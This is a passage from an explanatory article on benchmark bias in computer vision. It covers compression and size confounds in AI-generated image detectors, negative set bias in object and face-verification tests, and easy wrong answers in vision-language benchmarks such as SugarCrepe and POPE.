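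Pos-same and neg-same required a separate training set for each test image, which no ordinary dataset has. But a dataset comes close to pos-same if each class has its own source. The score then goes up if the test images come from the same sources, and goes down on images from elsewhere, where the link between processing and class disappears or reverses.

### Real photographs in JPEG, generated images in PNG

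Tests of programs that detect AI-generated images are prone to this bias because their real and generated images nearly always come from different places. Real photographs come from the web, usually as JPEG files of many sizes. Researchers make the generated images themselves and save them as PNG, a format that keeps every pixel exactly, in the few fixed sizes that the generators produce. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues point out in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) that researchers had noticed a similar problem by 2013, in a dataset that used different JPEG quality for doctored and untouched photographs.

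Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined six datasets for detecting generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, while all or most of the real ones had been JPEG-compressed. In four of the six, the real images also varied in size while the generated ones did not. They then studied GenImage, which pairs ImageNet's photographs with about as many images from eight generators. A ResNet-50 trained on images from one generator detects new images from that generator almost perfectly but does poorly on those from most others.

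They re-saved the test images as JPEG at quality 95, a change few people would notice. Average accuracy across generators was then 53.9%, where guessing gives 50%, because the detectors now classified most generated images as real. This alone does not prove that they had learned to recognise JPEG compression, since compression might also erase the traces that a generator leaves. Real photographs have no such traces to lose, so Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed photographs of faces and compressed them step by step. This is how often a detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly called them real:

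| File | Classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The detector had learned to treat compression as a sign of a real photograph. Image size was a similar clue, through the same resizing traces that Saleknia and Sabokrou found in dataset classification. Detectors did worst on real photographs close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

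Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated images with matching compression and, for the three generators that produce 512 × 512 images, similar size. This left less than a quarter of the training data, about 75,000 images instead of 320,000. Average accuracy across all generators nevertheless rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer. (They also compressed the PNG test images for the new detectors, so the two sets of figures do not come from identical files.)

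One score fell by about 7 points, for a detector trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on images from Wukong, another generator with 512 × 512 output. The detector had relied on image size, which raised its accuracy on Wukong, as in pos-same, but lowered it on generators with other output sizes. Format and size had therefore inflated some of GenImage's scores and lowered others.

### Bias and fragility

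Detectors also fail on compressed images because heavy compression destroys the evidence. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, distinguish this lack of robustness from bias by checking which way compression moves a detector's score, the estimated probability that an image is AI-generated. If compression only destroys evidence, scores for real images rise towards 0.5 and scores for generated ones fall towards it, so the two average shifts cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both shifts go the same way.

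They trained three versions of a detector on 800 real photographs and 800 matching generated images, and averaged the shifts over many JPEG quality levels:

| Training images | Shift for real images | Shift for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Random compression of both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Compressed real, uncompressed generated | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Uncompressed real, compressed generated | +0.62 | +0.25 |

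Swapping which class was compressed in training reversed the direction of the error. A standard robustness test, which compresses all test images equally, gave very similar accuracy for the two biased versions. Similarly, all-diff barely differed from the baseline in the study of encoders.

Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors for bias from compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale, and found some bias in every one. With one detector, AIDE, stronger compression pushed scores towards "real" but raised accuracy on one pair of datasets, so someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that compression helped.

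*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a similar misleading result on GenImage, where one detector's score seemed to improve under heavy JPEG compression. Re-saving every image at the same quality beforehand halved the improvement, and nearly all of what remained came from one generator whose tiny images had been enlarged. The detectors' rankings stayed the same.

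A mismatch in format does not always inflate a detector's results. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) presents a detector first trained on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. After its developers retrained it with PNG files for both classes, it did consistently well on PNG and on JPEG at two quality levels.

### Scoring every combination of formats

The most direct way to measure the effect is to vary format independently of class in the test set. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test sets. Each image has four versions: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another compressed format), and a simulation of three reposts on social media. Choosing one version for the real images and one for the generated ones gives 16 pairings. The paper scores detectors by AUC, on a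 scale where guessing gives 50, and defines the *format gap* as the average change in AUC when the real and generated images swap formats.

| Detector | Average AUC over 16 pairings | Worst pairing | Format gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 48.6 | 13.2 | 35.7 |
| GAPL | 77.6 | 45.7 | 26.4 |
| OmniAID | 89.0 | 70.3 | 12.7 |
| SimplicityPrevails | 92.1 | 88.6 | 3.0 |
| CuRe | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.6 |

Eight of the ten trained detectors had gaps of 5.7 points or more. NPR's worst score, 13.2, is far below what guessing would give. In that pairing, it ranked real images above generated ones most of the time, so it was responding strongly to the format. NPR scores 98.6 on GenImage in its usual form. That score comes from different images and cannot be compared directly with the 48.6, but the two together make it hard to attribute NPR's GenImage score to an ability to recognise generated images. The newest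 detectors have much smaller gaps, so the field has corrected part of the problem.

Xu and colleagues' own detector averaged 97.2, with a gap of 2.5. It uses no generated images in training. It compares an image's embedding with those of texts such as "an AI-generated image" and "a real image", then subtracts the effect of format, which it estimates from real photographs saved in 133 ways. They needed this correction because image embeddings separate compressed from uncompressed images almost perfectly, as Ramos and colleagues' probes suggested they would, while the embeddings of words such as "JPEG" barely capture the difference.

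### Removing the clue from the test set

A detector can sometimes tell real images from generated ones by their size alone. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web, all 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Classifying images as real only if they are 500 pixels wide would therefore produce one error in 26,033 images. Because of this, a high score on Chameleon does not prove that a detector recognises generated images. Pandey built a version with matched sizes to remove the clue.

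*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a face dataset in which the real images use one JPEG table and the generated images another. A JPEG table is the list of numbers in the file header that sets how much detail to discard. One detector scored an AUC of 0.9961 on this dataset, but it is unclear how much of that score came from the faces rather than the tables.

Re-saving every image in one format hides the file type, but it may leave traces of earlier compression and can also add new ones. *TextFake* (2026), a benchmark of 20,000 screenshots and documents, removed the metadata and saved every image as JPEG at quality 99. Compression this light may leave traces of an earlier, heavier round. In the dataset described in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), the real images were originally WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels,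 so saving everything as JPEG would have compressed the generated images twice along the same grid, and a detector could have learned to look for that.

Guillaro and colleagues avoid the mismatch by passing 51,517 real photographs through an image generator that reproduces their content, so that the two classes differ as little as possible except in the traces of generation. They also tested 16 detectors, including their own, on a version of GenImage with similar compression for both classes. Their detector scored 89.3% and the next best 79.0%, while five scored 51.3% or below. Some of those five had been trained on images from older generators, so unfamiliar images may account for part of their failure.

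The method used to match image sizes can change which detector performs better. Synthbuster, another benchmark, pairs generated images with camera photographs more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than most generators' output. Pandey matched the sizes in two ways and compared an experimental detector, trained without generated images, with one trained on 162,000 of them. When Pandey shrank the photographs, the experimental detector caught 4.4 percentage points more of the generated images at the same false-alarm rate. When Pandey cropped them instead, it caught 9.7 points fewer. Pandey considers neither method neutral, since shrinking leaves its own traces and a crop shows only a small part of the scene.

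## Negative set bias: what the benchmark counts as everything else

A car benchmark needs pictures without cars as well as pictures with them. Its *negative set* is the collection of images, or of boxes cut out of images, that count as not showing a car. These examples stand for the rest of the visual world, which is far too large for any dataset to cover, and *negative set bias* arises when they stand for it badly. (The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are a negative set too.)

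Torralba and Efros ask whether a negative set is *representative* and whether it is *sufficient*. A representative set contains the kinds of things a system would meet in use, in the right proportions. A sufficient set contains the examples that force a model to learn the object itself instead of something that usually appears with it. A small random sample of the world could be representative and still leave out a rare case the model needs.

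### Boats and water

Torralba and Efros use boats, which nearly always appear on water in photographs, to illustrate the sufficiency of a negative set. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 50 show a boat on water and the other 950 show no water. A model that detects only water will rank the 50 boat pictures first and score an AP of 100. If 50 of the other images are replaced with empty lakes and beaches, the model will rank the 100 pictures of water first, in no particular order, and its AP will fall to about 52. A model that recognises hulls and sails will score 100 on both versions.

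The training images usually have the same gap, so training does not favor the boat over the water as a cue, and the test will not show which one the model uses.

Panda, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Contemplating Visual Emotions*, found negative set bias in datasets of photographs labelled by emotion. They trained a neural network on Deep Emotion, the largest such dataset at the time, and gave it a photograph of a New Orleans amusement park that has been closed since Hurricane Katrina. The network classified it as amusement with 99.9% confidence, but nine out of ten students in their lab recognised it as sad. Deep Emotion's "amusement" class is full of amusement parks, and the rest of the dataset contains no sad ones.

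They also looked for such gaps systematically. Existing networks named the objects and scenes in each picture, and for each of the 200 most common ones Panda and colleagues calculated the *conditional entropy*

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the pictures containing that object that are positives. In the first version of the boat test, every picture with water shows a boat, so p is 1 and H is 0. With the empty lakes added, p is one half and H is 1, its highest value. An object with an H of 0 gives the answer away whenever it appears.

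In Deep Emotion, about 30% of the objects appeared only in sad pictures or only in pictures that were not sad. Balloons and sweet shops, for example, never appeared in sad pictures. For anger, about 55% of the scenes were one-sided in the same way. This method can find only clues that match the networks' labels, and it does not show that a model uses them. But it shows which negatives are missing, so it partly tests whether the negative set is sufficient.

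The missing negative images can be hard to find. Panda and colleagues built a test set in which the same kinds of objects and scenes appear with different emotions, and they could keep only 3,045 of the about 60,000 images they collected.

### How a few false alarms change the score

Whether the negatives are representative matters most when they greatly outnumber the positives, as they do in detection. Precision depends on both:

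precision = (recall × positives) / (recall × positives + false-alarm rate × negatives)

The detection tests of 2011 had 10 positives and 20,000 negatives. Suppose a detector has found 8 of the 10 cars by some point in its ranking. If it has also raised 2 false alarms, its precision is 8/10, or 0.80. Two more false alarms would lower precision to 8/12, or 0.67, but would raise the false-alarm rate only from 0.01% to 0.02% and lower accuracy only from 99.98% to 99.97%.

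A small change in the mixture of negatives can cause this. Suppose the detector wrongly accepts one in 10,000 ordinary boxes, but one in 100 boxes that show a van. It raises 2 false alarms on 20,000 negatives with no vans, and about 4 if 200 of them are vans. The same detector therefore scores noticeably lower on a test set in which 1% of the negatives are vans than on one without any.

The number of negatives affects precision too. Pooling 20,000 negatives from each of six datasets would produce 12 false alarms instead of 2 at the same false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and precision would fall to 8/20, or 0.40, even if all six datasets had identical negatives. Torralba and Efros therefore kept the total at 20,000 when they included negatives from other datasets, so that a random ranking would score the same in both tests.

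### Swapping the negatives

Their experiment approximates the world's negatives by combining those of all six datasets. They trained a detector on one dataset, as before, and then tested it twice. In both tests the positives came from the detector's own dataset. The negatives came from that dataset in one test and from the combined pool in the other. These are the AP scores:

| | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
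|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, own negatives | 67.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 97.7 | 74.5 |
| Cars, pooled negatives | 53.8 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 65.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 |
| Percent drop | 20% | 18% | 16% | −8% | 0% | 6% |
| People, own negatives | 67.4 | 68.6 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 100 | 76.7 |
| People, pooled negatives | 52.2 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 71.5 |
| Percent drop | 22% | 15% | 21% | −5% | 0% | 7% |

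The scores on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 9 to 15 points for both cars and people. Changes of about 5 points may be chance, because some native scores here differ by that much from those in the 2011 cross-dataset grid, which used the same set-up. PASCAL's car detector, for example, scored 62.1 in the grid and 56.3 here. The small rise for ImageNet and the small fall for MSRC are therefore weak evidence of a real change.

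Torralba and Efros give two opposite explanations for the datasets whose scores held up. They think ImageNet's negatives were varied enough to prepare a detector for the other datasets' negatives, whereas Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy. The table alone cannot separate these explanations, but the cross-dataset grid helps. ImageNet's car detector scored 60.7 on its own test set and averaged 49.9 on the other five, while Caltech-101's scored 100 on its own and averaged 22.2 on the others. A detector that accepts only tidy side views of cars will raise few false alarms on any dataset, because little else looks like that, but it will also miss most cars.

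The pool is also limited to images from the six datasets, so if none of them had a picture of empty water, a water detector would pass as a boat detector in both tests. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether a negative set is sufficient. Torralba and Efros left that question for later work because a general test would need a huge number of labelled, unbiased negatives.

Some of the borrowed negatives may also be unlabelled positives. Tommasi and colleagues point out that an image labelled "people" in a collection of whole scenes may also contain a car. If annotators had missed two cars among the 20,000 boxes and the detector had ranked both highly, these correct detections would have counted as false alarms and lowered its precision from 0.80 to 0.67. Checking the highest-ranked false alarms would show how often this happened.

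### Later repetitions

Tommasi and colleagues tried the reverse design in 2015, using AlexNet's features. They trained cow classifiers on one dataset and tested them on cows from three others. In one version, the test negatives came from the same dataset as the test cows, and in the other they always came from the training dataset.

| Trained on | Native score | Average elsewhere, with new negatives | Average elsewhere, with familiar negatives |
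|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| SUN | 40.1 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| ETH80 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| MSRCORID | 97.7 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

The classifier trained on MSRCORID lost 76 points when tested on new cows and new negatives. Testing it on the same new cows with MSRCORID's own negatives recovered 36 of those points, though some of the recovery may have come from those negatives being easy for any classifier. The choice of negatives made little difference to the classifier trained on ETH80's toy cows, because it mostly fails to recognise real cows. Tommasi and colleagues conclude that negative set bias persists whichever features represent the images.

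Panda and colleagues ran a test closer to the 2011 design. For each emotion, they trained a classifier on 500 positives and 2,000 negatives from one dataset, then tested it on 200 positives from that dataset and 4,000 negatives, either from the same dataset or from others. Their third dataset, WEBEmo, contains about 268,000 stock photographs found by searching for a long list of emotion words.

| Emotion | Deep Emotion: own, other negatives | Emotion-6: own, other negatives | WEBEmo: own, other negatives |
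|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 90.6, 79.0 | 92.4, 83.6 | 83.9, 83.4 |
| Fear | 86.0, 80.8 | 81.1, 76.0 | 83.0, 84.8 |
| Sadness | 81.9, 61.4 | 89.2, 82.1 | 89.9, 90.6 |

The largest drop was 25%, for sadness in Deep Emotion. If these scores are plain accuracies, as in the other tests, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 95%, because negatives make up 95% of the test, and would beat every figure in the table. The scores would then be a good measure of false alarms but a poor guide to how well the classifiers recognise emotions. On that assumption, Deep Emotion's classifier must have called about 22 percentage points more of the new negatives sad.

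WEBEmo's scores hardly changed. All the classifiers were trained on the same number of images, so WEBEmo's advantage must come from what its images show, not its size. It is also unlikely to be an easy dataset in the way Caltech-101 was. In a separate test of classifying emotions as positive or negative, a model trained on all of WEBEmo averaged 72.8% on the other three datasets, while models trained on those datasets averaged between 55% and 64% on datasets other than their own.

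### Pairs of faces

In face verification, a program must decide whether two photographs show the same person, so the negatives are pairs of photographs of different people. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) introduced Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which became the standard test, with 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs.

The non-matching pairs were drawn at random, which makes them easy to tell apart. According to *Cross-Age LFW* (2017), the two people often differ in sex, race or age, so a program can reject many pairs without comparing facial details. *Face Recognition via Centralized Coordinate Learning* (2018) gives an average age gap of about 15 years for non-matching pairs and 5 for matching ones.

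*Fine-grained face verification* describes a variant of LFW known as Similar-Looking or Fine-Grained LFW. It keeps LFW's matching pairs but replaces the non-matching ones with 3,000 pairs of different people who look alike, picked by crowd workers, so it nearly isolates the effect of the negatives. People scored 99.85% on LFW and 92.03% on the variant. Nearly all of the extra mistakes were probably on the look-alikes, in which case people took about 16% of those pairs for the same person.

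Identical twins are even harder to tell apart. In *Goldilocks Test Sets for Face Verification*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) tested 15 face-recognition models on LFW and on ND-Twins, a new set whose non-matching pairs are identical twins.

| Test set | Non-matching pairs | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Random strangers | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Similar-Looking LFW | Look-alikes that people picked | over 97% | 92.0% |
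| ND-Twins | Identical twins | 71.6% | not tested |

The matching pairs in ND-Twins are also harder than LFW's because they differ in pose or in indoor versus outdoor light, so the twins may not account for the whole drop. The models are several years newer than the survey of people. Even so, people did worse than models on the one set people had picked for its difficulty.

Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, obtained similar results with 21,120 pairs of photographs of 80 sets of celebrity twins. Twelve models that averaged at least 97% on five standard tests, including LFW, scored between 73% and 77% on the twin pairs. People can do better with high-quality photographs. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues cite, 25 people averaged 93% on pairs of such photographs of twins, and they chose moles, scars and freckles as a reason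 for over 40% of their correct answers.

The models seem to ignore such marks. Zang and colleagues took twelve photographs of a twin with a distinctive mark under one eye, erased the mark, and found that the embeddings barely changed. They found the same with two other sets of twins. One explanation they offer is the boat problem again. They estimate that far fewer than 1% of the people in a typical training set are identical twins, so a model can separate nearly everyone in it without using moles. Another is that training usually includes mirrored copies of each photograph, which move a mark from one cheek to the other. They retrained a model without mirroring, and its accuracy of 78.6% was not significantly different from before, so mirroring is probably not the main cause.

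### Which strangers count

How similar the people in non-matching pairs should be depends on the use. Someone who steals a passport will probably choose one from a person of the same sex and of similar age and appearance. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measured how such pairing affects the *false match rate*, the share of non-matching pairs that a program accepts as the same person. It used 195 billion comparisons between photographs of people born in 24 countries. Within each country, pairing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth raised the rate more than tenfold compared with random pairing. NIST concluded that random pairing understates the errors that would occur in practice. Its *FRTE Demographics* (results from March 2025) reports false match rates only for pairs of the same sex, age group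 and region of birth.

False match rates are much higher for twins. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) set each program's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of police photographs of different people of the same sex. At that threshold, five of the most accurate programs wrongly matched over 99% of identical twins and 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal twins.

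Zang and colleagues explain that programs can fail on 99% of twins in this test, while models score about 75% on the celebrity twins, because the two tests choose the threshold differently. NIST sets its threshold using unrelated people, as a working system would. Zang and colleagues set theirs using other twins, which makes it much stricter, so the model rejects more twins but also more genuine matches. The choice of negatives therefore affects a score by determining both which pairs the program must reject and the threshold it uses.

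A negative set can also be too small to measure low false match rates. Security standards call for rates of 0.01% or lower, but *Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data* (2026) points out that at this rate LFW's 3,000 non-matching pairs would produce less than one false match on average. By a common rule of thumb, a program that made no false matches on 3,000 independent pairs could still have a true rate of up to 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is ten times the 0.01% limit.

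### Images with none of the classes

Object detection benchmarks have a version of this problem when every image contains at least one of the benchmark's classes. VOC's annotators discarded images with none of the twenty classes, so the negatives for "sheep" are pictures of other classes, such as cows, cars and people, and a photograph of a goat alone in a field would have been excluded. Torralba and Efros warn that datasets containing only the objects of interest do not model the rest of the world.

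In use, a camera may see mostly empty images, meaning images that contain none of the detector's classes. Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 images that each contain at least one of its classes, and it finds 800 objects and raises 200 false alarms. Its precision is 0.80. Now suppose that in use there are nine empty images for every non-empty one, and that the detector raises one false alarm per 20 empty images. The 9,000 extra images add 450 false alarms, and precision falls to 800/1,450, or 0.55. The original test could not have shown this drop because it had no empty images. Empty images are easy to add, but someone must check that they contain none of the classes.

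### Borrowed and mined negatives

The simpler of the two remedies Torralba and Efros suggest is to add negatives from other datasets, as in their own experiment. This needs no new photographs, but someone has to check the borrowed images for unlabelled positives. Images from different datasets also differ in resolution, compression and style, which lets a model tell the datasets apart. If all the pictures of cars in a training set come from PASCAL and many of the pictures without cars come from elsewhere, a model can do well by learning to recognise PASCAL images. Borrowing positives from the same sources reduces this risk.

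An older twins dataset drew its matching and non-matching pairs from different sources. Each matching pair consisted of two separate photographs from LFW, while each non-matching pair was cropped from one photograph of both twins. Zang and colleagues note that a classifier could have learned to detect whether two faces came from the same photograph. The best method scored just over 72% on this test, and it is unclear how much of that score depended on facial features.

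The other remedy, which Torralba and Efros credit to the VOC organiser Mark Everingham, is to *mine* hard negatives. Standard algorithms search a very large unlabelled collection for images they classify as the target, and people then remove the ones that do show it. This finds rare confusing cases, such as empty lakes, far faster than random sampling, but the resulting dataset is biased against the algorithms used for the mining.

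Suppose detectors A and B each wrongly accept 1,000 images from a pool of 100,000 negatives, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark uses A to mine its negatives, the test set consists of A's 1,000 mistakes. A fails on all of them and B on about 10, so B's error rate looks a hundred times lower, although the two detectors have the same error rate on the full pool.

The bias is smaller if different algorithms make the same mistakes, and the evidence on this from faces is mixed. Wu and colleagues first built ND-Twins from the pairs that were hardest for a face-recognition model. None of their models did better than guessing on these pairs, but those models all had the same basic design. Wu and colleagues then made the selection less strict and limited how often any photograph could appear.

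*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) describes surveys built from the non-matching face pairs that each of several commercial programs scored highest within set ranges of difficulty. Across four surveys, only three pairs appeared in two surveys, and none appeared in more. This suggests that the programs make different mistakes, although even similar programs might seldom agree on the few hardest pairs in a large collection.

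Mined negatives are the right sample for some tasks. When police search a large database for a face, a human reviewer sees only the people the program scores as most similar, so random strangers would be a biased sample for testing reviewers. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) imitated such a search in its test of human reviewers by using a face-recognition model to choose non-matching pairs with high similarity scores.

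For other tasks, a benchmark's builders can correct the bias by adding a random sample of the negatives that mining passed over. In the example, they could add 1,000 of the remaining 99,000 images and count each one 99 times. A makes no mistakes on these, so its total stays at 1,000. B makes about 10, which count as 990, and its 10 mistakes on the mined images bring its total to 1,000 as well. This is weighting by 1/s again, and it works because the builders know each image's chance of selection. But B's total is based on only about ten images, so it could easily be off by a third, and the builders would need a larger random sample to distinguish two detectors of similar quality.

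## Wrong answer options as negative sets in tests of vision-language models

A *vision-language model* learns from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture. Most tests of these models offer a fixed set of answers, and the wrong ones act as the negative set. In a multiple-choice test these are the incorrect options, and in a caption test they are false captions, which the model should rank below the true one. In a test of *hallucination*, the tendency to describe things that are not in the picture, they are absent objects, which the model should say are not there.

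Torralba and Efros's question of whether a negative set is sufficient also applies to wrong answers. If they are too easy, a model can score well without doing what the test is meant to measure, just as a boat detector can score well by detecting water. Their other question, whether the negatives are representative, is harder to apply. Streets without cars occur with some frequency in the visual world, but most wrong answers exist only because a person or a language model wrote them for the test. The wrong answers to "What is the man holding?" have no natural frequency. Representativeness has a clear meaning only where the use itself supplies the alternatives, as in image search, where every other picture in the collection competes with the right one.

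Researchers usually check sufficiency with a *blind baseline*, a model tested without the image or without the question. If it scores clearly above chance, the remaining input contains clues to the answers.

### Choosing an option without reading the question

Suppose a picture shows a man with an umbrella at a bus stop, and the options for what he is holding are an umbrella, a surfboard, a guitar and a cake. Only the umbrella is in the picture, so a model can choose it without reading the question. If the options were an umbrella, a bus, a bench and a timetable, all of them visible, the model would need to read the question.

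Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, looked for this problem in three image benchmarks (MMStar, RealWorldQA and SEED-Bench) and three video benchmarks (NExT-QA, STAR and Video-MME). They gave five models from four families the image or video and the answer options but withheld the question. Average accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 61.1% when the models also had the question. They call this problem *easy-options bias*.

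Their explanation is that the correct option usually matches the picture better than the wrong ones do. To test it, they compared CLIP's embedding of each picture with its embeddings of the options and chose the closest option, which was correct 42.1% of the time. This matching accounts for much of the models' 51.6% accuracy without the question but leaves a gap of almost ten points. Some of that gap could come from the wording of the options. Running the models on the options alone would show how much of the 51.6% depends on the picture.

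Zhang and colleagues also report that the bias affects over 80% of questions, but this overstates the problem because they count a question as affected if at least one of the five models answers it correctly without reading it. If five models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 67% of questions with five options (1 − (4/5)⁵) and 76% with four. The measured shares, which cover five of the six benchmarks, range from 78.6% for MMStar to 93.7% for RealWorldQA. The share of questions that all five models answered correctly is better evidence, at between 13.7% and 35.4%, compared with well under 1% for independent guessing.

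MMStar already excluded questions that models could answer without the image. This filter could not remove questions that models can answer from the image and the options alone, and the five models scored 40% to 47% on MMStar when given only those.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the wrong options on two benchmarks. One model described each picture, and a language model used the description, the question and the correct answer to write 128 wrong answers. They sorted these into four groups by wording, and from each group a model similar to CLIP picked the answer that best matched the picture. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

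| Benchmark | Wrong options | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | Original | 79.6% | 62.3% |
| NExT-QA | Replaced | 50.4% | 25.6% |
| MMStar | Original | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| MMStar | Replaced | 51.8% | 33.1% |

On NExT-QA, accuracy without the question fell close to the 20% expected from guessing, but on MMStar it stayed well above that level. The question's contribution on MMStar shrank from 22.5 points to 18.7, so the new options made the test harder without making the question matter more.

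The lower scores with the question are hard to interpret, because an option chosen for its fit to the picture may also be a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues inspected the new options by hand but did not run a study with human annotators. The procedure also favours options that mislead CLIP-like models, so it may penalise models with similar image encoders more than others. Mining hard negatives with one detector has a similar effect.

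### Captions that differ without the picture

Caption tests often measure *compositional understanding*, the ability to track which attributes belong to which objects and how the objects relate. Their builders create false captions by changing a detail in a true one. In one benchmark, the false version of "The boy is playing in the park" is "The park is playing in the boy", which a reader could reject without seeing the picture.

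Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 such benchmarks and ran blind baselines on several of them. One baseline was Llama 2, a language model with no access to images. It gives each word-piece of a caption a probability based on those before it, and the caption's log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms:

log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

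The baseline chooses the caption with the higher total. Every term in the sum is negative, so a longer caption tends to have a lower total, and the baseline favours short captions as well as plausible ones. Dividing by the caption's length removes most of this preference. Udandarao and colleagues also trained a small captioning model and tested it without images. These are the average accuracies on three benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%:

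| Model | SugarCrepe | VALSE | VL-CheckList |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the image | 72.9% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Llama 2, total likelihood | 70.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| Llama 2, likelihood divided by length | 52.5% | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| Captioning model without the image | 79.0% | 60.7% | 79.2% |
| The same model after further training on COCO | 82.4% | 62.5% | 78.3% |

A language model that is not shown the images comes within about two points of CLIP on all three. On SugarCrepe, much of its accuracy comes from caption length. Some of the false captions add an object to the true one, and Llama 2 assigns the shorter, true caption a higher total likelihood 92.0% of the time. When the likelihood is divided by length, accuracy on these captions falls to 16.3%, so a rule that always chose the caption with the lower score would be right 83.7% of the time.

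Extra training on COCO raised a captioning model's score on SugarCrepe because SugarCrepe's true captions come from COCO, and the model had learned how COCO's annotators write.

Results vary widely within a benchmark, which the averages don't show. Where SugarCrepe's false caption replaces one object with another, CLIP scored 90.9% and the best blind baseline 71.6%, so the picture clearly helps. Where the false caption adds an object, CLIP scored 77.2% and the best blind baseline 98.1%. Comparing averages doesn't reliably show whether a particular kind of question tests vision. The CLIP model here is a small, early version, so newer models may exceed the blind baselines by more.

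SugarCrepe filtered its captions so that neither a grammar model nor a common-sense model could tell the true ones from the false. The grammar model scored only 52.7%, close to guessing, but two related models trained for other language tasks scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL scored 79.5%. The filter removed only the clues that the filtering models could use.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, offering several of each per image, and not relying on a single model to filter them. They also recommend matching several images with several captions at once, as the Winoground benchmark does. If a test has two pictures and two captions, each true of a different picture, a model that ignores the pictures will choose the same caption for both, whatever the captions' length or plausibility, and will never get both right.

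In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) use balancing instead. They built their benchmark, SCoDA, from annotated photographs, replacing one object, attribute or relation at a time. They kept false captions that a language model rated about as likely as the true ones, then balanced the set until three text-only models scored between 48% and 50%. This is a stricter version of SugarCrepe's filter and has the same weakness, since a fourth model might still find a clue in the captions.

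### Absent objects

POPE, a widely used test of hallucination, asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects in three ways:

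- *Random* takes any of COCO's 80 classes that is missing from the photograph.
- *Popular* takes the missing classes that are most common in COCO as a whole.
- *Adversarial* takes the missing classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a picture of a kitchen.

The last two reflect mistakes that models made at the time. When Li and colleagues asked four models to describe photographs, about half of the absent objects the models mentioned belonged to COCO's ten most common classes.

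All three versions use the same photographs and questions about present objects, so any difference in score comes from the choice of absent objects. InstructBLIP's scores come from the 2023 study. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 newer models, including InternVL2.5-26B. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) counted how often LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" to the 1,500 questions about absent objects in each version.

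| Absent objects | InstructBLIP, accuracy | InternVL2.5-26B, accuracy | LLaVA-1.5-7B, wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 94.7% | 43 |
| Popular | 81.4% | 89.1% | 112 |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 84.7% | 182 |

LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates plausible objects four times as often as random ones. InstructBLIP's score falls 14 points from random to adversarial negatives. Among newer models, the drop is 10 points for InternVL2.5-26B and only about 4 for Ovis2-8B, from 92.3% to 88.6%.

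The choice of absent objects can also change how models rank. Neuhaus and Hein ranked their 17 models on each version by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). InternVL2.5-26B-MPO came third on the random version and last on the adversarial one. It answers "yes" readily, which causes few errors when the absent objects are far-fetched and many when they are plausible. PaliGemma2-3B, which answers "yes" less readily, rose from fifteenth to fifth. Nobody has recorded what people ask about their own pictures, so neither ranking is representative, but a person asking about a kitchen is more likely to mention a refrigerator than a giraffe.

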